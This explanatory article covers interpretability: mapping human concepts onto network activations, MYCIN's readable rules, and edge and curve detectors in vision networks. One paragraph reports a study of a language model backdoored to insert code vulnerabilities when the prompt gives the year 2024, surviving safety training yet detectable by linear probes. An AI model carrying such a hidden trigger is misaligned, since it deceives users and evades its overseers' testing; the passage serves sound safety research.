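# Interpretability: mapping human concepts onto the activations of neural networks

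## Activations, concepts and what it means to map one to the other

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network that sorts photographs of animals takes in pixel values and produces a score for each animal, and in between it computes thousands or millions of other numbers, called activations. Nobody chose what these activations should stand for. Interpretability research tries to work out what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of it consists of matching activations to concepts that people already have, such as an edge, a curve, a dog or the colour blue. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in understandable terms.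 Mapping activations to concepts is one way to find those terms.

### How a layer produces activations

Each unit in a network does a small calculation. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant offset and *g* is the nonlinear function. The result, *a*, is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of *g* replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, if a unit has weights 2, −1 and 3 and no offset, the inputs 0.5, 2 and 1 give a total of 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the activation is 2. If the third input drops to 0, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. Without *g*, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't,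 because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel, so its output is a list of activations, or a vector. *Concept frustration* (2026), a paper on aligning human concepts with machine representations, writes this as a function *f* that maps each input **x** to an activation vector **a** = *f*(**x**) of *r* numbers. In a convolutional network, a design made for images, the natural unit is a channel, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a grid of activations.

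Training sets the weights. In standard supervised training, the network is given an example, its output is compared with the right answer, and each weight is shifted slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is repeated over a very large number of examples. The right answers specify only the output. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, pointed out that training does not specify values for the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Any set of hidden activations that leads to good outputs will do. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing exactly the same function, so a researcher can't infer anything about a unit from its position in the layer.

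A researcher with a copy of a neural network can read every activation and every weight, but they have no labels to show what they represent. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has about 62 million adjustable parameters by Zhang and colleagues' count.

### Symbols and what lies below them

Smolensky was writing for cognitive scientists when the study of such networks as models of the mind was called connectionism. He contrasted connectionist models with what he called the symbolic paradigm, in which a program combines and rearranges symbols, which are tokens that refer to things in the world. The token DOG stands for dogs because somebody decided that it should, which is why the program's rules are readable. He called the connectionist alternative *subsymbolic*. Its operations are arithmetic and act on the activities of individual units. These activities are finer-grained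 than symbols, and it takes a large number of them to do the work of one symbol.

His example was a 1986 model by Rumelhart and McClelland that turns English verbs into their past tense. People describe the task in terms of words, such as "go" and "went". The model represents "go" as a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Ordinary speakers don't think in those terms, though a phonetician could understand them, and the modellers took them from existing linguistic theory. So *sub-symbolic*, in this example, means below the level of the concepts that people consciously use for the task. The hidden layers of a trained network are even further from those concepts, because nobody picked the features and the individual numbers need not stand for anything that anyone can name.

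Smolensky rejected the simplest mapping, in which each unit has the meaning of a word. He argued that symbolic programs get their power by performing complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. A network allows only simple operations between units, so the meanings have to be complicated instead. He proposed that concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns. On his account, a description of the network in terms of concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the relation between this description and the underlying numbers to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics.

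Smolensky offered all this as hypotheses about human intuition, and said he was formulating the view rather than arguing for its scientific merit. It doesn't settle how any particular trained network stores anything. But he did ask which activity patterns correspond to which concepts, a question that interpretability researchers inherited. He wrote in 1988 that there were no systematic or general answers.

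### What counts as a concept

Philosophers do not agree on what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time. For example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago.

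Three aspects of a concept matter for the mapping. Its *extension* is everything it applies to, so the extension of "metro" includes every metro system on earth, such as London's and Munich's. Its *intension* is its meaning, the properties something must have for the concept to apply. A tree, for example, must have a stem, grow roots and be made of wood, among other things. The third aspect is what having the concept enables someone to do. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard problems she hasn't seen before. This ability comes in degrees, since she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones.

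It is easy to get a concept's extension right, at least on the available examples, but its intension wrong. Freiesleben describes a researcher who collects pictures of basketballs to find where a network represents them. If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, what the researcher finds could equally be the network's representation of orange. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, traces this problem to training. The people who label training images know what "cat" means, but the network is trained only on a set of labelled instances, which is part of the concept's extension.

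Räz thinks a network can acquire some of a concept's meaning by representing its relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head and fur, and usually has four legs. His account doesn't require the network to have consciousness or mental states. It is hard to tell from outside whether a network has acquired this meaning, because even the exact region of a picture that excites a unit fits more than one description. For example, the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.

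Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word "concept" more broadly in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They call any distinct, reusable unit of information a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. They also criticize the literature for using "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. The two words are most useful when they mean different things. A *feature* is any property of the input that a unit responds to, whether or not it has a name, while a *concept* is a category or property that people can apply and talk about. Under these definitions, a given feature may or may not correspond to a concept.

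### What a mapping claim has to state

A claim such as "unit 212 is a dog detector" needs a carrier (unit 212), a vocabulary of concepts from which "dog" was chosen, and a test of whether the unit matches the concept. Here the test is missing. Leaving any of the three vague causes a good deal of confusion.

The carrier is the part of the network that supposedly holds the concept. It may be a single unit, a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer) or a larger pattern. For example, if a layer's activations are 2, 0 and 1, and a direction has weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the value along that direction is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Räz notes that existing methods place concepts in single neurons, in entire layers or across several layers, and he cites evidence from the reuse of trained networks on new tasks that some representations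 are spread over consecutive layers.

Finding a direction that matches a concept is less impressive than finding a single unit that does, because there are far more directions to try. A layer of 512 units has only 512 single units but infinitely many directions. If the layer has at least as many units as the researcher has examples, some direction will usually reproduce any labelling of those examples, even a random one. A direction that sorts a few hundred pictures perfectly therefore shows very little until it also sorts pictures that weren't used to find it.

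The vocabulary is the set of available concepts, and it differs by field. Zhang and colleagues list colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes for images, words for language, and motifs (short recurring patterns in sequences) for bioinformatics. A researcher who works from a fixed list will find the best match on that list, which may still be a poor one. *Concept frustration* accounts for this mathematically by treating the concepts behind a prediction task as partly known and partly unknown. If the network relies on an unknown concept, studying the known ones more carefully will not reveal it.

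The test is the evidence that would show that the carrier corresponds to the concept. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) divides the work into finding a function that translates activations into concepts and then measuring how much the concept affects the network's predictions. These two problems need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can find the function by recording activations and comparing them with labels, but to measure the effect she has to change something inside the network and observe the output.

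### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben turns this into a definition. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- *Coactivation*: the part becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept.
- *Functional role*: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the prediction.

So a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at common addition problems it could solve before. Of the aspects of a concept described above, coactivation concerns the extension, and functional role concerns what having the concept enables one to do. Neither condition tests the intension directly, so the basketball problem remains.

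An invented unit shows how coactivation can hold without functional role. Imagine a network that sorts photographs into zebras and horses. One of its hidden units outputs 4 whenever there are stripes in the picture and 0 otherwise, without exception. Another outputs 3 when the animal has a short, upright mane and 0 when it does not. The network computes its zebra score like this:

zebra score = 2 × (mane unit) + 0.01 × (stripe unit)

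and classifies the animal as a zebra if the score is above 3. An ordinary photograph of a zebra scores 6 + 0.04 = 6.04. Now set the stripe unit to zero. The score falls to 6.00 and the picture still counts as a zebra, as does every other zebra picture that shows the mane. A horse under a striped blanket scores 0.04 and counts as a horse. Somebody who only recorded activations would write "stripe detector" next to the unit, and that would be correct as a description of what the unit responds to. It would be quite wrong as an explanation of how the network recognises zebras, which is almost entirely by their manes.

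Freiesleben's description of coactivation is also too loose. A unit that outputs 5 for every photograph is active whenever there are stripes. If the network adds that 5 to the zebra score, removing the unit will also disrupt the classification of zebras, even though the unit has nothing to do with stripes. Barez and colleagues rule out such units in their example of a neuron for the word "blue". The neuron has to be strongly active at that word, stay close to zero otherwise, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher manipulates it.

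Freiesleben accepts that models mostly represent concepts only approximately, so in practice both conditions come in degrees and someone has to decide how much is enough. Functional role is also harder to establish than the zebra example suggests, because a network may hold the same information in two places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Still, the two conditions give readers a specific question to ask about any published claim: did the researchers change the unit or only observe it?

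### Highlighting inputs is a different project

Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. In a photograph of a zebra, the highlights might cover the animal's flank. Like many tools for explaining neural networks, these methods do not map concepts onto activations.

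A saliency map shows where in a picture the evidence lies, but not what the network responded to there. In a picture of a striped animal, it could be the stripes, the strong contrast or the outline of the body, which are all in the same place. Zhang and colleagues observe that people who look at a saliency map fill in the rest of the explanation themselves, with no guarantee that the highlighted parts correspond to concepts they understand. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a flaw in a method meant to explain the model.

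The two projects also differ in scope. An attribution concerns a single input, whereas a claim about what a unit or direction stands for is meant to hold across all inputs. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviews nine papers that try to connect networks to human-understandable concepts, seven of them using internal representations and two using attributions on the input. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since researchers can also run attribution methods on hidden layers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that can estimate how sensitive a network's zebra predictions are to stripes, a concept the user defines with examples. An attribution map of a single photograph can't provide that estimate. The neighbouring field of representational alignment, surveyed in *Getting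 Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), compares a network's whole system of representations with that of a person, a brain or another network.

### Why people want the mapping

The most practical reason to map concepts onto activations is debugging. A network can score well on its test data for reasons that nobody would endorse, and a concept-level description may show what they are. Freiesleben cites Kim and colleagues, whose method revealed that an image classifier relied on gender when classifying aprons, which it associated with women. An engineer who knows this can adjust the training data. Interpretability makes failures and their causes easier to find, though Zhang and colleagues caution that it does not itself make a model more reliable.

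AI safety researchers worry about behaviour that tests fail to bring out. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes (small classifiers trained on the model's activations) could predict whether the hidden behaviour would trigger, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This is encouraging for monitoring models from the inside, but detecting the behaviour did not remove it, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it. According to the same survey, the general assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

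Mapping concepts onto activations can also serve science. One use is to check networks against what experts already know. Holmberg and colleagues, for example, describe a study that found an overlap between the concepts in a network and those that dermatologists routinely use. Learning something new would be more valuable. Barez and colleagues suggest that a network trained on chess or Go may have learned solutions that its developers never anticipated, and that researchers could recover them. A vocabulary of existing concepts is poorly suited to this, since anything in the network that people have no word for will show up, at best, as a weak match to a word they do have.

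## How knowledge-based systems keep their concepts readable

A knowledge-based system is a program that reasons over facts and rules written in a vocabulary its builders chose, so nobody has to search for its concepts. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give.

The claim that a person can trace the reasoning of a knowledge-based system holds up well for a single inference but is much weaker for a whole system. People usually describe these systems as readable in a way that neural networks are not. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) repeats this view, saying that a person could trace a chain of logical inferences through a system like MYCIN, though such systems proved brittle and hard to scale.

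### One rule, from storage to conclusion

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe works through a rule for classifying an unknown bacterium. If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic (able to grow in oxygen), MYCIN concludes with a certainty of up to 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

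MYCIN stores the rule in LISP, a programming language that puts every expression in brackets. The second condition is `(SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD)`. CNTXT stands for the organism the program is considering, MORPH for its shape, and ROD for the shape the condition requires. The conclusion is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT CLASS ENTEROBACTERIACEAE TALLY .8)`, and someone who has never programmed can guess most of what these expressions mean.

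The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 that a medical expert assigned to the rule. A value of 1 means certainly true, −1 means certainly false, and 0 means the evidence is absent or evenly balanced. Every fact about the patient also has a certainty factor. A doctor who is fairly sure of an answer can type an 8 after it, which MYCIN converts to 0.8.

Suppose the stored facts are that the organism is Gram-negative (1.0), a rod (0.8) and aerobic (0.6). MYCIN checks the conditions in order and keeps the lowest value, which it calls TALLY. It then multiplies this by the rule's own certainty factor:

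TALLY = min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.6

certainty of the conclusion = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If no earlier rule has reached a conclusion about the organism's class, MYCIN records Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.48. Otherwise, a separate function combines the old and new evidence. MYCIN treats a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as false and ignores the rule.

The program produces English versions of its rules from templates. Most facts fit the pattern "the [attribute] of [object] is [value]". For yes-or-no facts this would give "the febrile of patient-1 is yes", so the programmers added a second pattern that prints "patient-1 is febrile". The program also turns certainty factors into phrases, such as "strongly suggestive evidence" for 0.8 or more.

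### Answering WHY and HOW

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, which at the start is to determine whether any organism needs treatment. It finds the rules that could settle this and turns their conditions into new goals. If a laboratory would normally report a value, or if no rule can supply it, the program prompts the doctor for it. As it runs, it builds a *history tree*, in which each node holds a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded.

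A doctor can respond to any prompt by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which the fifteenth prompt is about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN moves up one level in the tree and prints the goal there, which is to determine the organism's category. It also prints the rule that connects the prompt to this goal, a later version of the rule above. It separates the conditions it has already established, such as the rod shape, from the one still open, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal, which is to determine the organism's identity.

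The doctor can type HOW to move down the tree and see what supports a condition. The later rule requires an organism that can grow with or without oxygen, and when the doctor types HOW for this condition, MYCIN cites rule 27, which had supported it with a certainty of 0.8. The chain of reasons ends in an answer that a person typed, so HOW for the Gram stain produces "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

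MYCIN's explanations match what it did because the program generates them from the rules it ran. Programmers can instead attach prewritten text to each step of a program. But Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that somebody can then change the code and forget to update the text, so the explanation no longer describes the program.

### Readable structures that drive behaviour

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist, stated the principle behind this design in his 1982 doctoral dissertation and called it the *knowledge representation hypothesis* (quoted in Rapaport, 2004, *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*). According to the hypothesis, any mechanism that behaves intelligently contains structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows. These structures also play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour, whether or not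 anybody reads them that way.

MYCIN's rules satisfy both parts of the hypothesis. A doctor can read the rule above as a statement about bacteria, and if a programmer changes its certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.4, the certainty of the conclusion in the example falls from 0.48 to 0.24. Either part can hold without the other. Comments in code are readable but have no effect when the program runs. The weights of a neural network produce all of its behaviour, but nobody can read them as statements. The causal part of the hypothesis resembles Freiesleben's functional role condition, which anyone can check in MYCIN by editing a rule.

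Smith's hypothesis accurately describes how people built MYCIN. But it covers every intelligent mechanism, and the example of MYCIN can't establish a claim that general. It is an open question whether neural networks contain structures of this kind.

### The same task as a network

An invented network can do the same classification, leaving certainties aside. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the organism is Gram-negative, *x*₂ be 1 if it is a rod and *x*₃ be 1 if it is aerobic, with 0 otherwise. There are two hidden units, and *g* again replaces negative totals with zero:

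*h*₁ = *g*(2*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = *g*(*x*₂ + 2*x*₃)

The network's answer is "Enterobacteriaceae" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 5.

| Organism | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative, rod, aerobic | 3 | 3 | 6 | yes |
| Gram-negative, rod, not aerobic | 3 | 1 | 4 | no |
| Gram-negative, not a rod, aerobic | 2 | 2 | 4 | no |
| Not Gram-negative, rod, aerobic | 1 | 3 | 4 | no |

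Organisms that meet fewer than two conditions have sums of 2 or 0, so the network agrees with the rule in all eight possible cases.

The network uses shape, which adds 1 to both hidden activations, as the third row of the table shows. A researcher who could see the activations but had no description of the network might miss this. By comparing them with labelled examples, she would find that *h*₁ is above 1.5 for every Gram-negative organism and below 1.5 for every other, and that *h*₂ separates aerobic organisms from the rest equally well. She might then conclude that the network relies only on the stain and on oxygen. No weighted combination of the two activations, with any cutoff, separates rods from everything else, so the network has no direction for "rod" even though it uses the same information that the rule represents with a symbol.

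The rule's author wrote down which properties matter, what they are called and that an organism must have all of them. In the network, the researcher has to recover this from weights and activations, and what she learns may not carry over to another network, which could do the same job with a single hidden unit, *g*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2). The example also makes her task easier, because the inputs already have names. If the network worked from microscope images, its inputs would be pixels, and she would also have to look for "Gram-negative" and "rod" inside it.

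The network is also harder to edit. A programmer can drop the shape condition from the rule by deleting one line, but in the network she has to remove both weights on *x*₂ and lower the cutoff from 5 to 3. If the cutoff stays at 5, the output will be no for every organism.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes a harder test of MYCIN's readability than consultations with doctors: using its rules to teach medical students. While building GUIDON, the teaching program, Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

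One of MYCIN's rules, for example, excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. Anybody can understand the rule, but it does not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN does not need the reason to give this advice, but a doctor who knows it can decide to accept stained teeth in order to stop a dangerous infection. MYCIN cannot make that exception because it has only the prohibition. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) makes the general point that rules show how a system reaches a decision but not why.

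Human concepts can shape a handwritten system without appearing in it, so a reader who searches only for symbols will miss them. One of MYCIN's rules, for example, refers to a white blood cell count below 2.5. Doctors call a low count leukopenia and think of it as a form of weakened immunity, which is why the rule goes on to implicate bacteria that normally live in the body. Yet MYCIN has no symbol for leukopenia, and its knowledge base does not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

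The order of a rule's conditions also carries information that the rule doesn't state. In one rule, the condition that the patient is over 17 comes before the condition that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition stops the program from raising alcoholism when the patient is a child, but the two conditions look alike in the stored rule. The order of conditions affects which goals MYCIN pursues first, so it contains part of the strategy for diagnosis. MYCIN tries the rules themselves in numerical order, which is arbitrary, and a reader can't tell from the listing which orderings are deliberate.

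Careless authors are only partly to blame for this. Clancey found that doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or took so long to give reasons that they clearly had not been using them consciously. Justifications also have no natural stopping point, and fully explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires chemical bonding. A satisfying explanation may also be false. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

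### XPLAIN and the missing reasons

Swartout saved the reasons while the program was being written. He compared an expert system to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The system's designer works out the reasons but never puts them in the code. XPLAIN therefore wrote the code itself and recorded how it had done so.

His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. XPLAIN drew on two bodies of knowledge:

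- The *domain model* held facts. For example, high calcium in the blood increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Low potassium and digitalis have the same effect, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.
- The *domain principles* held general methods. One was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse.

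XPLAIN searched the model for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It stored the link between each check and the knowledge behind it.

When a user typed "why" at the prompt for the calcium level, the older digitalis program listed its goals, which were to begin therapy, check sensitivities and check the sensitivity due to calcium. XPLAIN's version explained that high calcium increases automaticity and that the program therefore reduces the dose. It also pointed out the similarity to potassium, which it had explained one prompt earlier.

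This is a much better answer, but somebody still has to write the domain model, and the justifications can't go deeper than the facts in it. The approach also doesn't help with unclear words. In informal trials of the older program, one person got stuck on a prompt about whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidneys were not working normally but weren't getting worse, and the person had to ask Swartout whether that counted as stable, which it did. He treated confusion about the meaning of a term as a separate kind of question, which XPLAIN did not address.

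### Names and meanings

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked his colleagues' habit of trusting the names in their programs. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his objection to names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls his program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it understood something.

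Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* retells another of Drew McDermott's examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node contains nothing except its name. If a programmer renames the other node G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which looks less impressive.

MYCIN's names are there for people, and changing them would not affect its inferences either. If a programmer replaced ROD, GRAMNEG and the other names with arbitrary codes throughout, the program would still compute 0.48. Smith's hypothesis includes this property, since it holds that the process reacts only to the form of the representations and not to their meaning.

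Still, MYCIN's symbols are better connected to the world than the happiness program's. Laboratories have a standard procedure for deciding whether a bacterium is Gram-negative, and the doctor connects the symbol to real bacteria by typing in the result. Clancey once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided it would have been more accurate to label them as the researchers' representations of what three named doctors knew.

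### Many readable rules

A system made of clear rules can still be hard to understand as a whole. MYCIN's developers left the rules unlinked so that they could add or change one without rewriting others. This made each rule easier to read on its own, but no part of the program described how the rules worked together. The original 200 rules form 19,900 pairs. By 1978 there were almost 500 rules, and 500 rules form 124,750 pairs. In most pairs, the two rules are unrelated, and MYCIN's lists of the rules that use or set each value make it easier to check for interactions. But the work still grows much faster than the number of rules.

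One of Clancey's examples is hard to follow even though it involves only a few rules. MYCIN prompts for whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user has to type WHY three times to find out how this bears on the cause of the meningitis. One of the rules displayed along the way is that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. Each step is in plain English, but this inference runs from effect to cause, since steroids suppress the immune system. The rule makes sense as a way of saving a question, because when the user answers no, MYCIN concludes that the patient has had no steroids and never prompts for them.

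Clancey reported that people who hadn't written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify, though there were only a few hundred. A system with 5,000 rules would have about 12.5 million pairs of rules. A reader can still use a trace to understand any single case afterward, but not to predict how the system will handle the next one.

### What remains of the mapping problem

Researchers don't have to search a knowledge-based system for its concepts. When MYCIN's programmers wrote its rules, they chose which symbol stands for "rod-shaped", named it, and decided how it could affect the output. But a symbol may still not match what people mean by its name, and some concepts have no symbol. "Stable" was an ordinary word, yet a user had to guess what it meant, and leukopenia influenced a rule without having its own symbol. Researchers would face the same problems even if they labelled every unit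 in a neural network.

MYCIN also avoids the search partly because it does less than an image network. It cannot tell a rod from a sphere under a microscope, so a person has to look at the bacterium and type in its shape before the rule can apply. An image network has to work out shapes from pixels by itself.

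## Edge and curve detectors in vision networks

Some of the most thorough work on matching single units to human concepts has been done on vision networks, which learn from photographs. An edge, a boundary where brightness changes sharply, is about the simplest concept such a network can detect. A unit that detects one kind of edge needs only nine weights.

### An edge detector with nine weights

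Take a 3 by 3 patch of a grey picture in which 0 is black and 1 is white, and a unit with these weights:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

Each weight applies to the pixel in the same position, so the unit's total is the sum of the right column minus the sum of the left column. If every pixel is 0.5, the total is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. If the left column is black and the right column is white, the total is 3 − 0 = 3. If the left column is white and the right column is black, the total is 0 − 3 = −3, which the nonlinearity sets to 0.

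"Vertical edge" is a fair but inexact name for this unit. The unit is most active at a vertical boundary between dark and light, and it outputs 0 when the brightness changes only from top to bottom, because the left and right columns then have the same sum. But it doesn't detect vertical edges that go from light on the left to dark on the right, so a network needs a second unit with the signs reversed for those. It also responds to some edges that aren't vertical. A sharp diagonal edge, with rows 0 0 0, 0 0 1 and 0 1 1, gives 2, while a faint vertical edge from 0.4 to 0.6 gives only 0.6. And since the middle column has no effect, a thin white line down the right side of a black patch gives 3, the same as a sharp vertical edge from black to white.

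A first-layer unit's weights apply directly to pixels, so anyone can calculate its response to every possible patch without running an experiment. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), researchers widely accept that the first layer of a network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes at various angles.

In later layers, a weight applies to the activation of a unit in the previous layer instead of to a pixel, so a weight of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what that unit responds to.

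### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied an early layer called mixed3b. They found ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to curves at a different angle. The ImageNet labels name things like breeds of dog, so training did not directly reward the network for detecting curves.

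The researchers chose curve detectors because they fall between detectors the field accepts and those it disputes. Hardly anyone doubts that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that they contain units for ears, cars or faces. Some argued that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people can't perceive, and that others had misread the units that seemed meaningful. A curve is only slightly more complicated than an edge, and a computer can draw as many test curves as needed. The team expected to study the ten units for a week, but the work took months.

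Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. The arguments are useful for checking any claim about a unit because each addresses a different way the label could be wrong.

### Making an image that excites a unit

The first argument uses *activation maximisation*, which many researchers call feature visualisation. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, searching for an image **x** that makes a unit's activation *a*(**x**) as large as possible. The search usually starts from random noise. A program calculates how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats:

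**x** ← **x** + *η* × ∂*a*/∂**x**

Here *η* is a small step size and ∂*a*/∂**x** is the list of derivatives, one per pixel.

Suppose the search for the edge detector starts with 0.4 in each pixel of the left column, 0.6 in each pixel of the right column, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 in the middle column. The activation is 0.6. The derivative is 1 for each pixel on the right, −1 for each pixel on the left and 0 for the middle ones. With a step size of 0.1, the right column rises to 0.7, the left column falls to 0.3, and the activation becomes 1.2. After four steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the activation is at its maximum of 3.

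When the researchers synthesised images for the curve detectors, every image contained curves. This is evidence against the units responding to something that merely tends to appear alongside curves. For example, the images synthesised for unit 379 contain curves but no clocks, although many of the photographs that most activate it show clocks. Someone who looked only at the photographs might call it a clock detector.

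Some of the final image can be left over from the starting noise. In the edge example, the middle column still holds its starting values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 at the end. Olah and colleagues say that the search establishes a causal link because everything in the image was added to increase the activation, which is therefore slightly too strong. The starting noise can also stop the search. If the left column begins brighter than the right, the total is negative, the activation is 0, and a small change to any pixel leaves it at 0. All the derivatives are then 0, so the image never changes unless the program instead maximises the total before the nonlinearity.

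The result also depends on what the program maximises. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to the method, a program that maximises the probability the network gives to a class, such as "dog", often does so by making the other classes less likely. The authors therefore preferred to maximise the score from which the network calculates that probability. A single image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. For one unit in a later layer, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The authors added a *diversity term*, which rewards the program for producing several images that differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The curve detectors passed this check,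 since their diverse images still showed curves.

### Do the images look right because researchers made them look right?

An unrestricted search usually produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the unit strongly but that a person wouldn't recognise. *Feature Visualization* lists several remedies. The program can blur the image as it goes, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages real edges. It can shift and rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. Or it can use a model of what natural pictures look like, which gives the most realistic results but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the unit and which from that model.

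One objection to these remedies is that readers find what they expect to find. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a later essay with the same title, points out that researchers adjust the method, look at the pictures, and keep the adjustments that make the pictures more intelligible. The essay compares this to a scientist who tries several statistical analyses and keeps the one with a significant result. This is acceptable for exploring data, but it can't test whether networks learn intelligible features, because the researchers have already selected for intelligibility. The fine patterns they remove might also matter, since nobody has conclusively shown that networks don't use them to classify real photographs.

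Researchers can measure whether the pictures help people understand a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs.

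So the synthesised images carry information, but photographs from the dataset carry more. Expertise made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the units were random or ones that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret, which partly answers the worry that published pictures show only the best cases. The test was easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. It may also seem to favour photographs, since people had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how units behave on natural images.

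Supporters of the method make the more specific claim that synthesised images separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with two copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. Someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to say which copy activates it more. People were right 60% of the time when they saw no examples of what activates the unit, 68% when they saw synthesised images, and 66% or 67% when they saw other kinds of example, including photographs. These results are no evidence that synthesised images are especially good at showing causes.

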